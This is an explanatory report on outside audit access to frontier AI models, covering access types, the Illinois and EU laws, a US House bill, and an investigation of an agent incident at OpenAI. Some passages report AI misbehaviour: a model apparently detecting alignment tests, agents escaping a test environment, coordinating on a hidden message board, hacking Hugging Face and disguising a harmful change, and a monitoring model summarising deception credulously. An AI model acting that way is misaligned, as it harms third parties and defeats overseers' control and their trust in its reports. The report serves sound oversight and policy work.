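# Mandated third-party audit access to frontier AI models when the developer controls the access process

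## What audit access is and which parts of it the developer controls

Audit access is the ability of an outside body to examine an AI developer's models, records and staff closely enough to judge whether the company's claims about safety and security are true. Most of the debate about it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies keep their most capable models closed, which means that the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) stay on servers the developer controls. Everyone else sends requests to those servers and gets answers back, either through a chat window or, for other software, through an application programming interface (API).

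An outsider with an ordinary account can learn a fair amount, but mostly about the product. The developer uses filters to block some requests, gives the model instructions the user cannot see, and caps the number of queries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these safeguards can hide how capable the underlying model is, and that the caps may leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Such a test also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers may run a dangerous system only inside the company, or offer it to selected customers with fewer guardrails. Outsiders cannot find such a system on their own, nor can they find training data, internal test results or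 the record of who approved a launch. They therefore need the developer's help to examine a closed model properly.

### Auditing a company and testing its model

People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, but the difference affects what an outsider needs to see. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures the properties of a model or of the organisation running it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation more narrowly, as one particular test whose results may inform a broader judgment alongside documents and interviews.

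In the narrower sense of the word, which is more useful here, an auditor checks whether the developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard or law, while an evaluator tests the model. One organisation may do both jobs. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and to hold back any model that scores above a threshold. An evaluator, who needs a working model, tries to get it to carry out attacks and reports how far it got. An auditor, who mostly needs documents and access to staff, asks whether the company ran its own test, whether it tested the version it later released, and who signed any exception.

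A company can have problems that a good test result on its model doesn't reveal. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness", in which outside assessors find the flagship product well controlled but don't examine an internal tool with wider permissions. Even so, most outside work so far has been model testing. The industry's own guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), excludes regulatory compliance. Legislators who want compliance audits therefore have to draw on experience with model testing, a somewhat different activity.

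### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for types of audit access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which takes three from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access.

| Kind of access | What the outsider gets | An example of what it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Whether the model writes working attack code on request |
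| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word fragment | Whether the model behaved well because it had noticed the test |
| White-box | Full access to the weights and to the model's internal activity, with the ability to retrain it | Whether a dangerous ability hidden by refusals returns after further training |
| Outside-the-box | Training details, source code, logs, documents and staff | Whether the company ran a test several times and reported the best run |

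*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Casper and colleagues accept that it is useful but stress that there are far too many possible inputs to test, and that a tester who sees only answers cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. These positions are compatible, since the first concerns the minimum for any audit and the second concerns what a rigorous audit needs beyond that.

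The grey-box example in the table comes from a real evaluation. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by making it understand that high scores might lead the company to remove the ability being tested or block deployment. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway. Apollo also had the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. OpenAI reports that 52% of the samples in that condition showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, against 0% in the comparison condition. The good behaviour may still be genuine, but the traces give readers a reason for doubt that black-box testing, which shows only the answers, would have missed.

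The labels in the table don't have settled definitions. Brundage and colleagues count reasoning traces as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count them as black-box. Casper and colleagues classify retraining a model on the tester's own data as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues as outside-the-box. A contract or statute that promised "grey-box access" without defining it would therefore let whoever wrote the technical annex decide what the access included. Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate component of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. That seems correct, since testers are often short of time.

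### One engagement, from admission to publication

Contracts between developers and outside testers are nearly always confidential and individually negotiated. OpenAI has disclosed more of its terms than most developers, publishing excerpts from its agreements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Other companies' terms may differ, but the access process follows much the same order.

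Audit access begins with the developer deciding whom to admit. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge what is meaningful. The outside body signs a non-disclosure agreement, and its only power at this point is to withdraw. OpenAI offers testers payment or free use of its models, never conditional on the findings, and some decline the money.

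The parties negotiate the scope of access, but the developer decides which models to include. By default OpenAI provides models meant for release, and it gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it. The developer can also choose the form of scrutiny. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it ran experiments to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. It asked outsiders to review those experiments rather than run their own, reasoning that few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment. That reason is fair, and the reviewers' comments did change the work, but OpenAI chose the question they answered.

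The developer sets the release date, which determines the audit schedule. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

The developer also provides the environment in which the evaluator works, such as an API account, a company laptop or a supervised room on the developer's premises. The evaluator usually brings its own harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the chance to retry after a mistake. But OpenAI, for example, asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because a bare interface can make a model look weaker than it is.

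The outsider has the most freedom during testing, when it writes the tasks and scores the answers. The developer still determines which version of the model responds, whether the filters are on, and how many requests go through. For GPT-5, OpenAI let testers in biology and cybersecurity work with and without the safeguards. Evaluators elsewhere have had more difficulty. The obstacles Brundage and colleagues list include model updates halfway through a test, software faults that appear only after hours of running, and weaker or compressed versions that providers substitute without notice when their servers are overloaded.

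The developer holds the records, and its staff find, select and hand them over. Sometimes the outsider receives a statement instead of a document. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation has some value because a false one would be embarrassing later, but METR could not check it against those results.

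The outside tester drafts the report, the developer checks it for confidential information and factual errors, and publication then requires the developer's consent. OpenAI's agreement excerpts require written approval before a tester publishes, and they define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt is looser and lets academic researchers publish results from model versions already available to the public. OpenAI defends the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after this review. Readers of the published version cannot know whether anyone softened a finding before publication.

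### The queue, the tooling and the logs

Much of the developer's influence over these stages comes from its control of the queue, the tooling and the logs, any of which can spoil an audit even if the developer never refuses a request. The queue determines when and in what order the developer serves requests. The tooling is everything the auditor works with, including interfaces, rate limits, filters and the physical or digital workplace. The logs are the records of what the developer and its models did, and the developer controls both which records exist and who extracts them.

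In 2026, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. Although OpenAI had refused nothing, SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the shorter schedule. It then received four days, NPR reports, citing the group's own disclosure.

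A rate limit in the tooling can be enough to keep an evaluator from finding a failure. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, independently each time. An evaluator who has time for only 300 tries will see no dangerous answer about 74% of the time (0.999 to the power of 300). With 3,000 tries, that falls to about 5%. The evaluator with 300 tries can truthfully report that it found no failures, and many readers will conclude that the model is safe, when the result is largely due to the rate limit. Limits on how much text a model can process have a similar effect on longer tasks. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised that limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI itself concludes that such a score is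 only a lower bound.

Accurate test logs can still mislead an auditor if others are left out. An auditor might ask for a model's internal test results, and the company might provide a complete, accurate report of one run. If four earlier runs had worse results, but the request did not mention them or nobody filed them, the auditor would get what it asked for without learning about the worse results. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit lasting months, with samples of the testing logs, could catch such cherry-picking. It would do so only in the areas the auditor sampled, and assuming the company was not actively deceiving the auditor.

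Crowded servers, a fixed launch date and careless filing can have the same effects on an audit as deliberate obstruction, and the auditor often cannot tell which is the cause. The developer also has legitimate reasons to keep some of these controls. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the model's token probabilities can work out parts of its architecture, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time.

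### Access by goodwill

While access was wholly voluntary, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues' survey of the field as of December 2025. Those given access before release rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Still, government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. A few evaluators who had good relations with developers gained more access. METR and Apollo have read reasoning traces in their OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5, and in mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

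The developer could withdraw the access it had given. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free or discounted computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Laws and bills have begun to give some auditors a right of access that does not depend on good relations with the developer. This could matter a good deal, because auditors have less reason to soften their findings if the developer cannot shut them out later. Yet such a right only addresses refusal, and on its own it would not have given SecureBio its fifth day of access, let alone its twentieth. It is unclear whether a legal right changes the result if the developer still runs the queue, supplies the tools and extracts the logs.

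## What the laws and bills entitle an auditor to

As of December 2026, a private auditor has almost no legal right to examine a frontier developer. Illinois has enacted a right of access, but it does not begin until 2028. A bill before the US Congress would create a stronger one. In the European Union, only the regulator and the experts it appoints have the power to examine a model. California and New York require developers to publish safety information but give auditors no rights. The accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

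### The Illinois Act and the federal bill

In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It applies in full to large frontier developers, which are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, its documented plan for managing catastrophic risks (roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage). Each must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

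The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as useful because it leaves roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law will need. The duty to publish a framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors will be checking new documents. The Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, and the first report may not appear until late 2028 or after.

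Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It contains two separate rights of access. Section 4(c) would require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit compliance with their own framework. Section 5 would require "very large" developers to also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to continuously assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer is large under the bill if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

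The bill has not moved far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, but nobody had released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls the shape of their AI legislation unclear. Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining the Democratic leadership, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband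 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act is therefore most useful as a detailed draft of what an access right could contain.

The bill could also preempt the Illinois audit. Section 9 of the July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois Act among the laws that section targets. According to Trahan's November summary, state laws would instead stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would then have to decide which laws qualify.

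Audit access would be an awkward case. Illinois requires an audit of all the developer's duties under the relevant section of the Act, including its transparency reports. Section 4(c) of the bill limits the audit to the framework but gives the auditor more to examine. A developer may be able to avoid the conflict, because the version that the Illinois General Assembly engrossed before final passage lets it comply by following a designated federal law if that law requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits.

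### Laws that rely on disclosure, and a voluntary accord

The Illinois Act's definitions, thresholds and structure closely track California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the California and New York laws generally rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Advocates had pushed for an audit requirement in those laws too, but according to MultiState, neither law includes one, and lawmakers removed one from the RAISE bill before it was final.

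SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and, when it releases a model, to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois repeats both duties. A developer that had invited no evaluators could apparently satisfy the summary requirement by saying so, which might be embarrassing but would not give an evaluator access.

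Two other California proposals deal with auditors. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and it offered certified companies some protection in lawsuits over harm. Under that version, a developer that did not want certification would have no obligations to those bodies. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to file complaints about them. A register may help a developer or a regulator find a reputable auditor, but the auditor's contract with the developer would still set the terms of access.

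The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord has no legal force, so an auditor could not use it to gain access if one of these companies refused.

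### The European Commission's power to examine a model

The EU AI Act contains the most explicit right to test a model, and it gives that right to a public authority, the European Commission. The Commission supervises the developers of what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, mainly through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation the Act requires them to draw up and any further information it needs to assess compliance.

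Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself when the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf. It can request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, expressly including source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission request measures from the developer, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

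The Commission also sets the deadline. Each request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the period within which the developer must respond, and the possible fines for not responding. The developer therefore loses an important part of its control over how long access takes. The Act made these enforcement powers available from August 2, 2026.

A private auditor's right is still indirect, because the Commission must first decide to evaluate a model and then appoint the auditor as an expert. Article 92 leaves the details, including how the Commission selects and involves outside experts, to implementing acts that the Commission must adopt. "Appropriate technical means" could cover anything from a filtered API account to supervised work on the model's weights, so an expert's working conditions depend on those rules and on the wording of each request.

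Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds nobody qualified. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version on the market, any reasoning traces it produces, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

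The EU Code of Practice contains a more detailed commitment on tooling than any of the American texts. It is softer in other ways, because words like "adequate" and "appropriate" qualify what evaluators get, and the developer is the first to decide what those words mean. The AI Office can press a signatory that gives too little, but the evaluator has no procedure for demanding more.

### The answers side by side

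| Text | Who is entitled | To what | How fast | Who sets security protocols | Who settles an access dispute | Who sees the unredacted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | A third party the developer retains | "Materials", including unredacted versions of published documents | No time stated | Developer | No procedure; only the state attorney general can sue | Developer and auditor; the state receives a redacted copy |
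| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) (bill) | A third party the developer retains | Materials, records, personnel, systems | "Timely" | Developer | No procedure; federal and participating state attorneys general can sue | Developer and auditor; probably the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | A licensed IVO the developer retains | The same list, unredacted | "Timely", on request | Developer, if "narrowly tailored" | No procedure; the IVO can refer a violation to the attorneys general | Commerce Department and developer at the same time; US attorney general on request |
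| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 (law) | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, information, the model, source code | Within a period the Commission sets | Commission, through implementing acts | Commission first, then the EU courts | The Commission; these articles require no public audit report |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluators the developer selects | The model, reasoning traces, the version with the fewest safeguards | No fixed period | Developer | No procedure for evaluators; AI Office oversees signatories | Evaluator and developer; the AI Office through the developer's own reporting |
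| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (laws) | No auditor | Nothing beyond published information | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | No audit report |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | An external auditor, with no enforceable right | No enforceable right | No enforceable deadline | No binding rule | Nobody with legal power under the accord | No enforceable right |

The section 4(c) row includes "probably" because two provisions of the bill conflict. Section 4(c) requires the developer to send the government a redacted copy of the audit report. Section 4(f), the general redaction rule, requires a developer that redacts a publication to also send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. The better reading is that the department gets both, because the audit report is among the publications section 4(f) covers. The attorney general would still get only the redacted copy.

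### What "reasonably necessary" gets an auditor

Illinois and the federal bill both use the words "reasonably necessary" to limit an auditor's access. The Illinois Act gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" to do the job it assigns. How much access that provides depends on what counts as a material.

A developer has a good argument that the Act entitles an auditor only to documents. The Act's only example is the unredacted version of what the company has published. The security protocols it allows include limits on taking notes, copying and removing materials, and a requirement to review them on the premises. These rules suit documents, and some of them make little sense for an interview or a running computer system.

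The auditor's lawyers could answer that the Act requires the report to assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. It's hard to see how anyone could do this well without talking to the staff. The Act also requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors in other fields routinely interview people. A court might well agree, but the auditor would first have to argue this with its own client, and the Act appoints no official to settle the dispute.

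Section 4(c) of the U.S. House bill copies much of the Illinois wording but removes most of the basis for that argument by listing records, personnel and systems alongside materials. It also adds the word "timely" but keeps the Illinois protocols almost unchanged, so a developer could still insist on a supervised room and forbid notes.

Section 5 requires the protocols to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any material limitation on scope, access or information.

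To see how much the differences matter, suppose a developer's framework promises a cyberattack test before every release. The auditor wants to see the logs of every run of that test and to interview the engineer who ran it. The developer declines the interview and offers only the final test report, which the auditor can read in three weeks, in a supervised room, without taking notes.

In Illinois, an auditor can object that the materials the developer provides are not enough. If the developer refuses to provide more, the auditor can resign, or finish the audit and describe in the report the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed. A careful reader might notice that the description includes no interviews or logs, but the Illinois Act does not require anyone to explain why. The penalty section of the engrossed text covers a developer that fails to have an audit performed as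 the Act requires, but does not mention refusing access. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires, though no court has yet ruled on this.

Under section 4(c), the engineer counts as personnel and the logs count as records. The company would have to argue that neither is reasonably necessary, and it would probably lose because the framework deals specifically with this test. It is unclear whether three weeks counts as timely. The ban on notes would stand. Penalties apply to any violation of section 4, so the attorney general would not need to show that the whole audit had failed.

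An IVO working under section 5 could challenge the ban on notes too. The company could reasonably stop it from copying the test's code, but would struggle to explain why recording each run's date and scores endangers a trade secret. If the company still refused, the IVO would have to describe any material limitation in its report, which goes to the Commerce Department and the company on the same day. The IVO could also refer the refusal to the attorney general, and the bill expressly penalises a breach of the access provision.

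The power to refer a violation matters because an auditor's contract may otherwise prevent it from reporting one. Illinois lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements, and its audit provisions make no exception for complaints to the state. The whistleblower protections in the engrossed text cover employees who are responsible for safety risks, but not outside auditors. Other laws might protect an auditor that reported a refusal, but a small firm would want to be sure of that before reporting.

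### Where section 5 is weaker than it looks

The rule that limitations must go in the report is probably the most valuable part of section 5, because it applies even if the parties disagree about what was necessary. It also gives the developer a reason to cooperate beforehand. Its weakness is that it covers only "material" limitations, and the IVO, which the developer chose, judges which ones are material.

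The requirement of "timely" access is vaguer than it needed to be, since the bill sets deadlines in hours or days elsewhere. A developer has 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and 14 days to answer an IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the answer. The lack of a deadline for access also weakens related deadlines. An IVO that decides an earlier finding no longer holds has seven days to submit a supplemental report, but the seven days run from its decision, which a developer can delay by being slow to provide evidence.

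Under the bill, the developer must give an IVO timely access to unredacted materials upon request, which leaves the developer room to schedule the visit. The sponsors' explanation, a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes broader access, available "at any time".

An official who thinks a developer has redacted too much of the public report can request a review, and the Commerce Department then has 30 days to decide. The drafters could have given the department 30 days, or three, to rule on a refusal of access as well. As drafted, a refusal can be referred for a possible lawsuit, which is a poor way to get access within a week.

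Oddly, section 5 lists only trade secrets and confidential business information as permitted reasons for security protocols, while Illinois and section 4(c) also let the developer protect cybersecurity, national security and public safety. A company can call its model weights a trade secret, which addresses the most obvious concern. It would find it harder to justify restricting test answers about making a pathogen, for example, which are dangerous to the public but not commercially valuable. The drafters may have wanted to prevent vague appeals to security, but a developer could fairly object to this result.

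The Commerce Department could fix some of these defects by regulation. The bill gives a new Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on licensing and overseeing IVOs, including minimum requirements for assessments. Those rules could define "timely". To get a licence, each IVO must submit a plan of its methods, and it can lose the licence if it departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work. An IVO could cite its approved plan when it demands access, but it might equally write a modest plan that it knows developers will tolerate.

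These provisions would take time to apply and would cover few companies. The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the department first licenses an IVO with capacity, or later for a company that grows past the very large threshold. Frontier developers below that threshold would be subject only to section 4(c), and only if they met its own thresholds.

### Auditing compliance without querying the model

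DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. Specifically, the Act requires an audit of the developer's compliance, much of which an auditor can check without querying the model.

Records and interviews can settle whether a company kept a promise like the cyberattack one described earlier, but they may not be enough for a promise that filters will block at least 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons. If an internal report gives a success rate of 99.4%, an auditor who reads it can confirm that the company measured the filters and recorded a passing result. But suppose an evaluator then sends the released model 500 such requests of its own and 40 get through, a block rate of 92%. Either the company's test was too easy or something has changed since. In Illinois the developer can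 say that its report is all the material reasonably necessary to check compliance. The auditor can reply that a good audit sometimes repeats a control instead of relying on the client's record of it. That seems right for this promise, but under the Act the auditor has to establish it.

An auditor also gets less access if the developer promises less in its framework. Illinois requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as setting risk thresholds and securing model weights, but it sets no minimum level of safety for most of them. If a developer promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor would have little to verify and little reason to demand logs. This gives developers an incentive to write vaguely. The federal bill would reduce that incentive by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

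Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill comes much closer to a right to query the model, because the IVO has the harder task of judging whether the developer's measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company's paperwork would be weak evidence of that. The IVO's licence plan must also describe the benchmarks it will use, and running them requires access to a model.

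The access provision lists materials, records, personnel and systems, but not models. A developer could argue that "systems" does not include models, citing section 5(h), on extra assessments, which mentions them separately when it refers to changes to a developer's "model, system, or operations". The IVO has the stronger argument, because the list ends with all other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. Adding "including the models themselves" would have avoided the dispute.

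There are sensible reasons to limit some audits to documents and staff. An auditor that is good at checking controls may be poor at testing a model for dangerous biological capabilities, and each extra party with deep access to the model adds a security risk. The main danger is that readers will take a finding of substantial compliance to mean that an independent party tested the model and found it safe.

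### The queue, the tools and the logs

Illinois does not regulate how long an auditor waits for access. The federal bill's requirement that access be "timely" would help an auditor facing a delayed start, but it wouldn't guarantee enough time for testing afterwards. Access as short as SecureBio's four days with Astra could be timely if it began promptly. An IVO would be in a better position because section 5 gives it a continuing role, so it could return for more access. Under Article 92, the Commission can set a deadline for providing access, but that doesn't determine how long the test lasts.

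Neither the Illinois Act nor the federal bill mentions query limits, filters, computing power or the version of the model that the auditor receives. An IVO could report that a rate limit had spoiled its test, but not a problem it had failed to notice, such as receiving a weaker version of the model under the same name. The EU Code addresses part of this problem by providing for evaluators to receive the version with the fewest safeguards.

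Illinois has a stronger rule on false statements than the federal bill. Its Act forbids a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, wherever it makes the statement, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The wording seems broad enough to cover a lie to the auditor. The federal bill forbids false statements in a developer's transparency reports and penalises material misrepresentations in its formal replies to an IVO's findings, but it has no express rule against misleading the IVO during the assessment. The attorney general would have to treat such deception as a breach of the duty to grant access, which might work for a withheld document but less well for a misleading conversation.

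Logs get the least attention. Neither text requires a developer to log every internal test run, and "records" can only mean records that exist. The retention rules start too late to help. Illinois makes the developer keep the full audit report while a frontier model remains deployed and for five years afterward, and section 5 of the bill makes the developer and the IVO keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. A company that ran a test five times and filed only the best result would break neither rule. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could require fuller records as part of the minimum standards for frameworks. In Illinois, the state emergency management agency can recommend changes to the Act in a yearly report, the first due by January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

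## An outside investigation in practice: METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its San Francisco offices to investigate a serious security incident. No law required OpenAI to admit them, and the company largely set the terms of their access. The researchers' unusually detailed account of those terms shows how much the queue, the tooling and the logs matter even when a developer is mostly willing to help.

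In July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing them on hacking problems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

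### Seven questions and two days

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises ideas METR had already published about how to investigate such incidents. METR wanted AI companies to log cases in which agents act against people's intentions, 44 of which it had documented in an earlier report. It also wanted independent researchers to lead the investigation of the worst cases, or at least review it in depth.

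Under these proposals, investigators would try to find out what the agents did and why, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR wanted outsiders to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough version would include experiments that remove parts of the training data to see which mattered. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

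On July 29 OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation that would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six resemble questions in METR's proposals, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out METR's questions about training, wider patterns and worse behaviour. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

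These are mostly an evaluator's questions, because they concern the models and not the company. An auditor would have asked who was supposed to be watching the agents and whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. They would also have asked why, as The Decoder reports, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its models had carried out the hack. IAPS's policy analysis *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one, but the investigators had no mandate to find out whether that was true.

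OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software repository that later housed the message board on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Those limits are reasonable for a study of that attack. But OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine either activity, and almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later.

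The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI planned a two-day visit to its premises and then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free API credits and estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth.

### Reading the evidence with OpenAI's model

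The team used the credits mainly to read transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read them all, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. This made the rate limit very important. At the team's request, OpenAI raised it from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third.

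If the roughly 1,300 transcripts the team eventually received averaged five million tokens each, a single pass through them would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. The team ran twelve such searches on the full set. At the first limit, they would have taken about 32 hours of a two-day visit, not counting time to follow up on the results.

OpenAI also gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that stop it from helping with cyberattacks. The transcripts were full of hacking, so the filters had at first interfered with the analysis. METR calls access to the unfiltered version crucial. With only two days on site, a slow response to the request for it could have ruined the first visit.

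The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made up most or all of the rest. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just hacked another company has an obvious safety rationale, but it limited the investigators to reading what the model had done. They could not run experiments on it, such as giving it the same task without a message board to see whether it still tried to cheat.

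They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to analyze transcripts. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk calling the AI analysis "very credulous". The team did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

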